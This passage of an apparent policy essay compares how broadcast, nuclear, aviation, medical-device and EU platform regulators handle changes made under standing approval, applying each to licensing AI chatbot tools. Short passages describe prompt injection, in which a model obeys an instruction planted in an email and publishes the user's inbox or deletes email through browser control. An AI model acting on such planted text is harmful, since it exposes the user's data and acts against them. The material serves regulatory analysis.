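The CRTC's approval let TSN show different live national programming on its second feed, up to a limit of 10%. TSN then combined this permission with wording from an earlier decision and launched TSN2. Score Media, a competitor, objected that TSN was treating the combination as authority for a new channel. The CRTC acknowledged that TSN had "combined authorizations in an unexpected manner", as quoted by Cartt.ca, but found that TSN2 complied with both the condition on multiple feeds and its policy on time-shifting (showing the same programmes at a different hour).

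The same thing could easily happen under an AI licence that relied on standing authority. A regulator might approve one tool that reads the user's email and another that posts to websites, assuming that each would be used alone. With both tools, the model could follow an instruction planted in an email and publish the contents of the inbox. The regulator would need to limit combinations as well as individual tools, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools.

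By 2012, Canadian pay and specialty channels no longer needed an amendment for each channel they added, as the CRTC noted when it approved Leamington's services. The additions must be consistent with the obligations in the existing licence. If this rule is applied strictly, each new channel must meet those obligations by itself, as each of Leamington's services must.

This permission probably still applies, since there is no sign in the 2023 switch to conditions of service that the CRTC meant to bring back individual applications. However, the CRTC could replace the permission by order.

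Cable channels also need distributors to carry them. During the dispute over TSN2, nearly all distributors carried the channel, but Rogers Cable did not. The CRTC could let TSN offer a channel without guaranteeing it an audience, which makes a general permission less risky for competitors.

### Why American stations carry more subchannels

The Leamington and Corus decisions allowed ten subchannels, three in Leamington and seven for Corus. KAXT-CD, a small station in San Francisco, has offered eleven subchannels on its own. Ion Television has dozens of stations, and each sends eight channels. The ratio of American to Canadian subchannels is much larger than the ratio of their populations, which is a little more than eight to one, even though these American stations carry unusually many channels and Canada may have a few more subchannels than those in the two decisions.

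Population may still matter more than that ratio suggests. A company can pay for a set of old comedies once and then run them as a channel on stations across the country. According to Jacobson's *Weigel To FCC* (2026), Weigel Broadcasting has built a largely successful business on such networks. Even if the same share of households used antennas in both countries, an American network would have more than eight times as many potential viewers to sell to advertisers. It would also have more stations to choose from. According to Butts, the United States has about 1,760 low-power television stations and another 397 in a related class, besides its full-power stations.

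But a country doesn't need a huge population to support subchannels. Australia has fewer people than Canada, and its Seven and Nine networks each offer several. Until 2009, Australian law barred commercial broadcasters from adding any subchannel except a single high-definition one. The growth that followed suggests a legal barrier can hold back channels that broadcasters want to offer. The comparison is imperfect because Australia had a ban rather than an approval process, and cable and satellite television have never been as common there as in Canada.

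Most Canadian viewers subscribed to cable or satellite, so a subchannel had to be carried on those systems to reach them. Canadian law could help, as when it required Videotron to carry the signal that Corus moved to Ottawa. American multicast channels have no right to carriage, so a station must negotiate with each cable company. If carriage rights were decisive, Canadian stations should have been more eager than American ones to add subchannels.

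Carriage rights may, however, help explain why the regulators chose different rules. An American station that adds a subchannel imposes no duty on a cable company, but a Canadian station sometimes does, so the CRTC has a reason to hear from other companies first. The same reasoning would support reviewing browser control more closely than a new voice, because a chatbot that submits forms affects the people who receive them.

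Concerns about money and picture quality also discouraged Canadian broadcasters from adding subchannels. Some American broadcasters worried about picture quality too. Stations owned by CBS mostly avoided subchannels until 2013, although the rules allowed them.

The amendment rule probably explains only a small part of the difference. A five-month review is a short delay for a channel that may run for ten years, and the CRTC had encouraged stations to apply since 2009. More stations would probably have applied if many had seen a profitable opportunity. The rule could have mattered more for small stations, for which the application itself is a burden, or for experiments that a broadcaster would try only if it could start and stop them easily.

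The balance would be different for AI because developers replace features and models much faster. A delay that barely affects the value of a television channel could use up much of the useful life of an AI feature.

### What went wrong under the freer rules

The clearest American problem concerns ownership. The FCC limits how many stations one company can own in a market, partly to protect competition and the variety of viewpoints. But a company can get much of the benefit of a second station by putting a second major network on a subchannel of the one it owns. KBMT in Beaumont, Texas, for example, has carried ABC on its main channel and NBC on a subchannel.

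The American Television Alliance, which represents cable and satellite companies, raised this practice in the FCC's 2018 review of its ownership rules. In its 2023 order on hosted subchannels, the FCC said the practice was growing but left it to that review. It thought any decision should apply to all subchannels, whether a station hosted them or broadcast them itself.

Any one subchannel may not have looked like a threat to the ownership limits, and a regulator might have approved all of the first few applications. But case-by-case approval would at least have let the FCC track how many subchannels were being added. A practice is harder to correct once it has spread. If the FCC now ordered KBMT in Beaumont to drop its NBC subchannel, for example, viewers would lose NBC on that station.

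## Nuclear plants and the Boeing 737 MAX: who decides that a change needs approval

American regulators let nuclear operators and aircraft manufacturers make the first judgement about most changes, even though a bad decision about a reactor or an airliner can kill people. The operator of a nuclear plant decides whether a change needs a licence amendment, using a test written by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Boeing had similar room to judge how much a change to the 737 MAX's flight-control software mattered. It misjudged the change, and the software contributed to two crashes.

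### The nuclear screening test

Before a plant runs, its operator gives the NRC a final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and procedures and shows how the plant would cope with various accidents. The operator must keep this report up to date. Under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, it may change what the report describes, or run a test the report does not cover, without asking first. There are two conditions. The change must not require an amendment to the technical specifications, which are operating limits contained in the licence itself, and it must not meet any of eight criteria. In plain words, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online copy of the rule, requires an amendment if the change would:

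1. make an accident analysed in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of safety-related equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of an analysed malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not analyse;
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not analyse;
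7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of analysis that the operator used to show the plant was safe.

Suppose an operator wants to switch to a more accurate computer program for predicting how hot the fuel would get if a coolant pipe broke. The first six criteria do not apply because the plant itself stays the same, so accidents and malfunctions become no more likely and no worse, and no new kinds appear. The seventh does not apply because the temperature limit for the metal tubes around the fuel is unchanged, and the new program predicts that the fuel would remain below it. But the old program is a method described in the safety report, so the eighth criterion requires the operator to get an amendment unless the NRC has already approved the new program for this use.

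The rule requires approval even for a better calculation, because an operator could otherwise make a plant look safer by changing the arithmetic. Adjusting part of an existing method needs no amendment if the results are more cautious than before or essentially the same. In comments the NRC collected on draft guidance, one reviewer suggested the example of running the same method on a workstation instead of a mainframe, with results that always differed by less than 1%.

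An AI regulator would need a rule like the eighth criterion. Otherwise a developer could pass by choosing outdated tests, such as Anthropic's older set of browser attacks. The rule might let developers switch to harder tests freely but require approval for easier ones.

Under the fifth criterion, browser control would probably need approval. If the safety report for a chatbot covered only conversation and web search, it would not analyse an accident in which the chatbot deletes the user's emails. Interactive flashcards clearly would not need approval. The first four criteria would be harder to apply because they require knowing how often things went wrong before the change and how often they will go wrong afterwards. AI developers often have only a few weeks of tests, whereas reactor engineers have decades of operating records.

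Even nuclear operators have disagreed about which changes need approval. Under the older rule, an operator had to ask whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). The NRC replaced this test in 1999 because operators were applying the criteria inconsistently. Operators also have an incentive to describe a change as something the rule doesn't cover, such as maintenance. During work on the guidance, the NRC had the drafters clarify that adding electrical loads to a safety system's power supply, or adopting a new fuel design, does not count as maintenance. An AI developer might be similarly tempted to call a new tool a bug fix.

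### What the regulator sees afterwards

The operator must record why each change made this way needed no amendment. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of procedure changes and tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. NRC inspectors can examine the full evaluations, and the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) explains how to check whether a change should have had approval. The NRC therefore learns much more about these changes than the FCC learns about a new subchannel. But 24 months would be a very long interval for AI, since a developer could add and withdraw several tools before it had to report the first.

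The rule also handles combinations better than the CRTC did in TSN's case. The operator compares each change with the plant as it now stands, including earlier changes not yet in the published safety report. Under an AI version, a developer that wanted to let its chatbot post to websites would have to consider that the chatbot could already read email. The disadvantage is that the baseline moves with each change, so ten changes that each raise a risk minimally could together raise it a good deal, unless some other limit stops them.

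The self-screening has failed at least once, at great expense. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, after deciding that the new design as a whole did not need the NRC's prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked a little radioactive material, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The company closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency's staff had missed a chance to question the company's screening during a 2009 inspection.

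A full amendment review might not have saved San Onofre. The trouble came from a computer model that wrongly predicted how steam would flow around the tubes, and NRC reviewers could have accepted the same model. But an application would have made them examine the design before installation, whereas the inspectors checked a sample of the company's paperwork.

### Amendment times and the reform of 2026

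When an operator does need an amendment, the review has commonly taken about a year. The NRC's generic schedules allow 12 months for an exemption from its regulations and 12 months to amend or renew a licence for storing spent fuel, counted from when the agency accepts the application for review. The NRC says its newest schedules are about 47% shorter on average than the previous ones. It has set a nine-month schedule for an amendment that would let the nuclear fuel company Framatome work with uranium enriched to 6.5% at a plant it runs. Actual reviews can take longer or shorter than these targets. Nine months is about as long as the CRTC took over Corus's transmitters.

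With waits this long, it matters a great deal how many changes pass the screening test and so need no amendment. The NRC now wants more of them to pass. An executive order of May 2025 required the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, and on 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) announced what it called its most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* includes two changes to section 50.59.

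The first would let an operator use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change increases the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions by no more than a minimal amount. The assessment is a model of the whole plant that estimates, among other things, how often per year the reactor core would suffer damage and how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape early in an accident. The model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC must already have accepted the model in an earlier application. The operator would also have to preserve safety margins and "defence in depth", the use of several independent protections. The proposal applies this route only to the first two criteria and leaves the other six in place, although Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* describes it as also covering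 the consequences of accidents.

The second would loosen the eighth criterion. The NRC argues that computing has improved so much since 1999 that the rule now discourages operators from adopting more accurate methods. Under the proposal, an operator could get approval for a programme of checking its models against data and measuring their uncertainty. It could then switch to a new method without an amendment if the method passed the programme's checks. The NRC would therefore review how the operator decides to trust a model instead of reviewing each model. It expects this to help new reactor designs most, because their operators start with little operating data and will need to revise their methods as they collect more.

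AI developers are in a similar position, and a regulator that approved their testing programmes would not have to review each tool. However, the NRC does not think one generic programme would suit all methods, and would want a tailored one for each. An AI regulator might likewise find that a programme designed for browser tools is of little use for testing a voice mode, and would then have to approve many programmes instead of many tools.

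The reform had not taken effect as of the latest reports. Slides in the NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026) give 31 August as the end of the comment period and December as the expected publication date for a final rule. The agency also asked whether the changes would work for plants with digital systems, which suggests it is unsure how well the new test handles software. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had told reporters in July that the commission might not review the final version until early 2027. In late October the NRC finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order, but that was a different rule, about using test data from government demonstration reactors (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

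### How MCAS gained authority

Nuclear operators screen changes to plants that are already licensed, whereas the crucial change to the 737 MAX came while the regulator was still deciding whether to approve the aircraft.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acts without a pilot's command, and most pilots had never heard of it before the first crash.

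Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in steep, high-speed turns that airline pilots hardly ever make, and only when sensors measured both a strong g-force and a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). It could move the stabilizer by up to about 0.6 degrees. Then test flights showed a similar handling problem at low speed, and in 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. It also dropped the g-force condition for slow flight, because these manoeuvres don't involve a strong g-force.

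The combination was much more dangerous than one would expect from the larger number alone. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* notes that MCAS took its angle of attack from a single sensor. One faulty sensor could therefore now set it off in ordinary flight shortly after take-off. If the pilots brought the nose back up and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would start again and could move the stabilizer by up to another 2.5 degrees.

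This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, for a total of 346 (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*). MCAS was not the only cause. Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency.

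### Why the approval requirement missed the change

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the MAX before it could carry passengers, and did so in March 2017, about a year after Boeing expanded MCAS. The FAA therefore had the power and the time to examine the expanded MCAS.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test personnel knew Boeing had expanded MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people who decide how much training pilots need said they did not. Early on, Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition that would seldom operate, part of an existing system that adjusts the tail, so the FAA paid it little attention. Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the expansion. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the documents the FAA did receive contained no assessment of MCAS as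 one complete function.

Aircraft makers rate the effect of a possible system failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a more severe rating requires more analysis and more protection against single faults. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. It kept that rating when it expanded MCAS, so the change did not trigger the closer analysis that might have revealed how dangerous it had become to rely on a single sensor.

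Boeing's tests could not have shown that the assumption was wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had simulated the stabilizer's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it and set off several alarms at once. Indonesia's investigators added that the simulator tests never let MCAS move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. But Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says the company learned during development that pilots might not diagnose the malfunction quickly, and changed neither the design nor the training.

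The nuclear criteria might not have caught the expansion either. A company that sincerely believes pilots will stop the tail's movement in a few seconds could answer that a malfunction's consequences are the same, even though quadrupling how far a faulty system can move the tail seems to make them obviously worse. Clear criteria help much less when the design and the screening rest on the same mistaken assumption than when the company has its facts right and is tempted to ignore them.

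Delegation made it less likely that anyone outside the project would question the assumption. The FAA lets qualified employees of a manufacturer check compliance on its behalf, partly because it could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the House transportation committee counted the resulting conflict of interest among five main causes, along with pressure to compete with Airbus, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over its regulator. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing". The committee's main examples of this involved other parts of Boeing's aircraft, such as the protection of rudder cables, so they are better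 evidence about the FAA's general relationship with Boeing than about MCAS.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and other reports were less critical of the certification system. A panel appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that FAA certification was effective on the whole and that delegation should stay. This view is compatible with much of the committee's evidence, because the FAA can delegate checks on well-understood parts without also delegating the decision about which parts are well understood.

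This is the main danger for an AI regulator that relies on developers to classify their own changes. ChatGPT's extension for Chrome kept its name when it gained the ability to act in the user's tabs. A regulator that had classified it as a tool for reading web pages could keep treating it as minor, while the developer's engineers sincerely regarded the new ability as an improvement to an approved tool.

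### What Boeing and the FAA said

Boeing at first defended the approval, saying in March 2019 that the FAA had considered the final configuration of MCAS and found that it met all the requirements. That is hard to reconcile with what the FAA's certification engineers told the inspector general, unless the flight-test staff count as "the FAA". By September 2020, when the House committee published its findings, Boeing was acknowledging mistakes and said it had changed how it handles safety.

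In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. The FAA group they deceived, which was responsible for training requirements, then left MCAS out of its report on pilot training. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion of MCAS. If so, Boeing had not informed even some of the employees whose job was to explain the aircraft to the regulator.

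The FAA also defended itself at first. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that certification had been thorough and that FAA engineers and pilots had taken part in testing MCAS. That June a spokesman told the *New York Times* that expanding MCAS had not required another safety assessment because the change did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the FAA considered to be high-speed cruise. The change was therefore exempted because it did not affect the riskiest part of the old system, even though it created a new danger in a different part. In June 2020 the agency's new head, Steve Dickson, told senators that both Boeing and the FAA had made mistakes, and that nobody had fully understood the implications as the design changed.

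The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report on* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The investigators, Boeing and the FAA gave broadly similar accounts of how the expansion escaped review. They differ more over how far anyone at Boeing meant to hide it.

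### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. A company that applies for or holds a certificate for a large passenger aircraft must now tell the FAA about any system that can act without a command from the crew to operate a function needed to control the aircraft or to change its flight path or speed. The company must provide details including how the system works, how it can fail, and a safety assessment, even if the FAA has delegated the checking to the company's own employees.

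After its first submission, the company must still disclose anything new it discovers and any change to the design or analysis that would materially alter what it told the FAA. The FAA must also set several points during certification at which it checks whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the price of an airliner. The FAA also may not delegate certain findings about critical design features until it has reviewed the company's assumptions about how people will behave.

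These rules would very probably have brought the expanded MCAS to the right engineers' attention. Their most useful feature is that the initial duty to describe a system depends on what it does, not on how dangerous the company thinks it is. People who want an FAA for AI might copy this first. MCAS moved the tail without a command from the pilots, so Boeing would have had to describe it fully whatever its hazard rating. An AI law could similarly require a full description of any tool that can send, buy or delete something without the user's approval each time. The duty to report later changes is weaker, because the company must still decide whether a change is material. Boeing could have argued in 2016 that increasing the maximum tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees was not material, since it had kept the same hazard rating. A regulator can partly fix this by writing the number into the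 approval, so that any increase above 0.6 degrees needs a new one. For an AI tool, the equivalent might be the number of actions it may take before asking the user, though few of the things that make such a tool dangerous are as easy to measure as the angle of a tail.

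## Medical software: approving planned changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical software before the manufacturer makes them. When a company applies to sell a device, it can describe the updates it plans to make and the tests each update must pass. If the FDA accepts this predetermined change control plan, the company can release those updates without another review. The plan gives the company standing authority, but this authority is much narrower than an American television station's because it covers only the listed changes and depends on test results.

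### When a software change needs a new submission

Most AI devices reach the American market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. A device with no predicate can use the De Novo process if its risk is low or moderate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval.

The manufacturer of a 510(k) device must file a new submission if it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change affecting safety or effectiveness requires a submission, with some exceptions.

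As with nuclear plants, the company applies the test itself and records the smaller changes in its own files. But the FDA's test also covers improvements. Retraining a model to miss fewer tumours could significantly affect its effectiveness, so the company may need a review before releasing the better version.

That review is slow by software standards. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the public summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. The median time from submission to decision was 162 days, with a range of 23 to 887. The median was 151 days for the 159 devices that used the 510(k) pathway and 372 days for the nine that used the De Novo pathway.

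Many manufacturers respond by not updating the model. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale, counts more than 1,500 AI devices authorized by June 2026 and reports that companies generally lock them after authorization. A locked model can still become less accurate, because hospitals buy new scanners and see different patients. A rule that delays changes can therefore do harm even if every review is careful. An AI rule that delayed a fix for prompt injection could do harm in the same way.

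### What section 515C allows

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, now in the U.S. Code as *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, lets a company change a device without a new submission if the change is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may require the company to set performance requirements for the changes, update the labelling and notify people if the device does not work as intended.

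The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it. A later applicant using the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version changed later under the plan. Otherwise, successive devices could differ more and more from anything the FDA had examined.

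The FDA explained how to write a plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the August 2025 version keeps the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, and plans are optional. In the FDA's webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said that if they and the company cannot agree on a plan, the agency may authorize the device once the company withdraws the plan. An AI regulator could do the same, so that a disagreement about future tools would not delay approval of the current one.

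### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

In the first part of the plan, the description of modifications, the company specifies what will change. In this example, it would say that it will retrain the model on more data, that false alarms must fall significantly, and that sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software detects) may not fall more than a set margin below the original. It would also say how often it expects to update the software, whether a person or the software itself will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

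The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will make and test each change. It covers four things:

- how the company will collect new data, and how it will keep the test data apart from the training data;
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will prompt it to do so;
- which measurements and statistical tests it will use, and what results count as a pass;
- how it will install the update, inform users and watch for problems afterwards.

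If a change fails its test and the company cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and abandon the change.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them. Such an assessment might have caught the problem the CRTC had with TSN, which combined two permissions to launch a new channel.

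Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether the company followed the protocol and met its pass marks. If so, it records the results and releases the update. It must produce the same evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own files. If either condition isn't met, the ordinary test applies, and the company will probably need to make a new submission. If it releases a significant change without one, the device is legally adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

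The manufacturer still judges its own changes, as Boeing did with MCAS. But it is much harder for the company to persuade itself that a change is minor, because it agreed to the pass mark before it knew the result.

### What falls outside

The FDA's examples show how narrow a plan is.

| Software | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining for fewer false alarms | Predicting instability before it starts |
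| Skin-lesion analysis for doctors | Running on more phones with good enough cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software to patients |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube check on chest X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes, or working with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

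Of these changes, detecting a collapsed lung is the most like adding a tool to a chatbot. In the example, the manufacturer trains the new function on X-rays it already had, and the function is as accurate as the feeding-tube check. The manufacturer still needs a new submission because the plan did not mention this function. Equal accuracy does not make the two functions equally safe, because missing a collapsed lung has different consequences from missing a feeding tube.

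In the intensive-care example, the company retrained the model only to improve its sensitivity, then noticed that it could also predict trouble. The FDA requires a new submission before the company can advertise this ability because the protocol contains no method for testing predictions.

A plan must generally keep the device within its intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* similarly describes the 2025 guidance as not giving blanket permission for new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A company will generally also need another submission to change the plan itself, since otherwise it could add any change it wanted.

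### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, a device made by Imvaria, has such a plan. It helps doctors decide whether a patient who may have interstitial lung disease, a group of more than 200 conditions, has one of them, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). The software reads a CT scan and returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", which specialists consider alongside the other evidence.

The FDA authorized the original version in 2024 but recorded reservations in its summary, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*. Imvaria had tested the software on scans of 300 patients. On the 137 scans that were detailed enough for its approved use, Fibresolve flagged 55% of the patients with IPF and left 82% of those without it unflagged (its specificity). A panel of five experts, using strict diagnostic criteria, flagged 20% of the patients with IPF and had a specificity of 95%.

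Imvaria's targets were for Fibresolve to be no less sensitive than the panel and to have a specificity above 80%. The FDA disagreed with this combination because both targets favoured the device. The panel's strict criteria made it miss most cases, so its sensitivity was easy to match, and 80% was far below the panel's specificity. The FDA also noted that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment. It still found a small probable benefit, and it required Imvaria to study the software on newer scans after launch.

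On 30 June 2025, Imvaria applied to add a plan, and the agency cleared it 130 days later, on 7 November, according to the FDA's (2025) database. The FDA's (2025) summary lists three permitted changes: altering the model's architecture, training it on new data, and adding inputs alongside the CT scan, potentially the patient's age, sex and lung-function results. Each new version must perform at least about as well as the old one.

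The company has since used the plan to make version 2. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Imvaria, describe this version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. (They date the plan to the original authorization, but the FDA's records show that it came in 2025.) Version 2 adds a second model that uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is how much air the patient can forcefully breathe out. If these data are missing, the software uses version 1.

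The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. These gains could be due to chance, but under the protocol version 2 only had to be no more than ten percentage points worse. It clearly met that standard, since the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity was a loss of 1.2 points.

The ten-point margin is generous. With an interval about this wide, a version that measured four points less sensitive could still have passed the comparison, although the plan also sets minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. If a company compared each version only with the one before, several small losses could add up, much as a series of minimal changes can at a nuclear plant. The FDA's guidance therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous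 version.

The choice of patients is more worrying. Imvaria justified version 2 with the same scans from 2005 to 2018 that had concerned the FDA because of their age, and it kept the 80% minimum for specificity that the agency had criticised. Testing successive versions on the same 300 people also makes the company more likely to settle on changes that happen to suit those people. A plan can therefore carry the original test's weaknesses into every later update. An AI plan that named only Anthropic's older browser attacks would have the same flaw.

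The plan probably saved Imvaria no time on this first update, but the savings begin with the next version. The plan's review took nearly as long as an ordinary 510(k) review, and a submission for version 2 alone might have taken about the same time.

### How many devices have plans, and whether they work

Almarie and colleagues report that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. Of those 28, 15 were in radiology and 17 came from American manufacturers. The count relies on public summaries, so it would miss any plan not mentioned in them. It is also a weak guide to how common plans will become, because the FDA did not issue its final guidance until 4 December 2024. Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers were still unsure how to use the plans.

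There seems to be no comparable count of which changes the plans cover, and no study of whether devices with plans have more recalls or failures after updates. Such a study would be hard to do well. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events does not capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries that Almarie and colleagues examined gave both sensitivity and specificity, so for most devices an outsider could not use the summary to tell whether an update had made the device worse.

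There is some evidence that manufacturers exceed their permissions. Almarie and colleagues cite a review that found nearly a fifth of AI devices marketed in the United States were advertised as having abilities outside their cleared uses. That finding concerns marketing rather than planned changes, but it is a reason to doubt that every company will make only the changes on its approved list.

The case for these plans rests mostly on their design. Fibresolve shows that a company can get a plan approved and use it within a year, and that the resulting update can be modest and apparently harmless, but one device can't show how often bad updates get through.

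### Intended use and pass marks for a general-purpose model

Fibresolve analyses one kind of scan and gives one of two answers, whereas ChatGPT's uses have no such boundary. If a regulator defined ChatGPT's intended use as helping people with tasks on a computer, the definition would cover browser control and almost any other tool, but defining it as answering questions in text would exclude even a voice mode. The regulator would have to list the permitted activities, and that list would resemble the list of approved tools in a licence like Corus's.

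Intended use also depends heavily on what a company offers its product for. The legal definition of a medical device covers software intended for diagnosis or treatment, so a developer that doesn't offer its chatbot for those purposes can often stay outside the FDA's rules even if many people ask it about their symptoms. This matters less for the intensive-care software, because a hospital sees only the predictions that the manufacturer has built into the product. But chatbot users can discover a new ability and start using it the same day, even if the developer hasn't advertised it.

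The lack of an agreed pass mark is at least as serious. Imvaria could check its software against diagnoses made by specialists, with tissue samples for 94.7% of the patients. There is no similar check for an assistant that answers email, books travel and fills in expense claims, and people may disagree about what it should have done. Prompt injection is easier to measure, but unlike lung disease, the attacks keep changing to get past the software.

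A new tool raises another difficulty, because the FDA's plans mostly require an update to be no worse than the existing version. That test works when both versions do the same job. But a chatbot without a browser can't delete someone's email through one, so by that test adding a browser can only make things worse. The regulator would have to decide how much new risk the tool's benefits justify, which it can't do just by comparing the new version with the old one.

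Plans work much better for changes of model. Suppose a regulator had approved browser control for ChatGPT along with a plan for replacing the model behind it. The protocol might require outside testers to supply new attacks for each model, and forbid release if the attacks' success rate exceeded a set maximum. OpenAI could then have released each new model that autumn as soon as it passed, and the regulator's findings on browser control would have stayed current.

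A plan would help less with tools that nobody had foreseen. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* discusses a European proposal to adopt similar plans. It objects that they cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee theirs. AI developers probably could have foreseen browser control a year ahead, since several were working on it. But writing a good test for a tool is harder than describing it. Anthropic, for example, learned how to attack its browser tool partly by running a pilot.

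The FDA has been cautious about software that behaves less predictably than Fibresolve. Its digital health advisory committee met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images instead of choosing from fixed answers. According to Healthcare Dive, an official said at the meeting that the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive device, one that keeps learning while in use, although it had authorized plans through all three routes to market. A year later the committee discussed generative AI for mental health, a field in which the FDA had not yet authorized any generative device.

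Generative devices also involve a second company, the model's supplier. Plans are designed for manufacturers that decide when their models change, as Imvaria does. If a manufacturer builds a medical assistant on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the supplier may retire the version the manufacturer tested. Unless its contract guaranteed access to that version, the manufacturer would have to get the new version through its protocol before losing access to the old one, or take the product off the market.

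## TikTok Lite and Grok: the European duty to assess a feature before launch

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess risks before launching a feature that could seriously affect the risks their service poses. This duty is weaker than the FDA's review of a manufacturer's planned changes before they reach patients, because nobody has to agree with the platform's assessment. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this duty and has used it against TikTok, over a feature that paid people to watch videos, and against X, over a function that let users digitally undress real people in photographs with the chatbot Grok.

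### What Article 34 requires

The duty is in Article 34 of the Act and applies to "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million average active users in the EU. They must identify and analyse the "systemic risks" that arise from how their service and related systems work or how people use them. According to the Commission, these risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to mental health.

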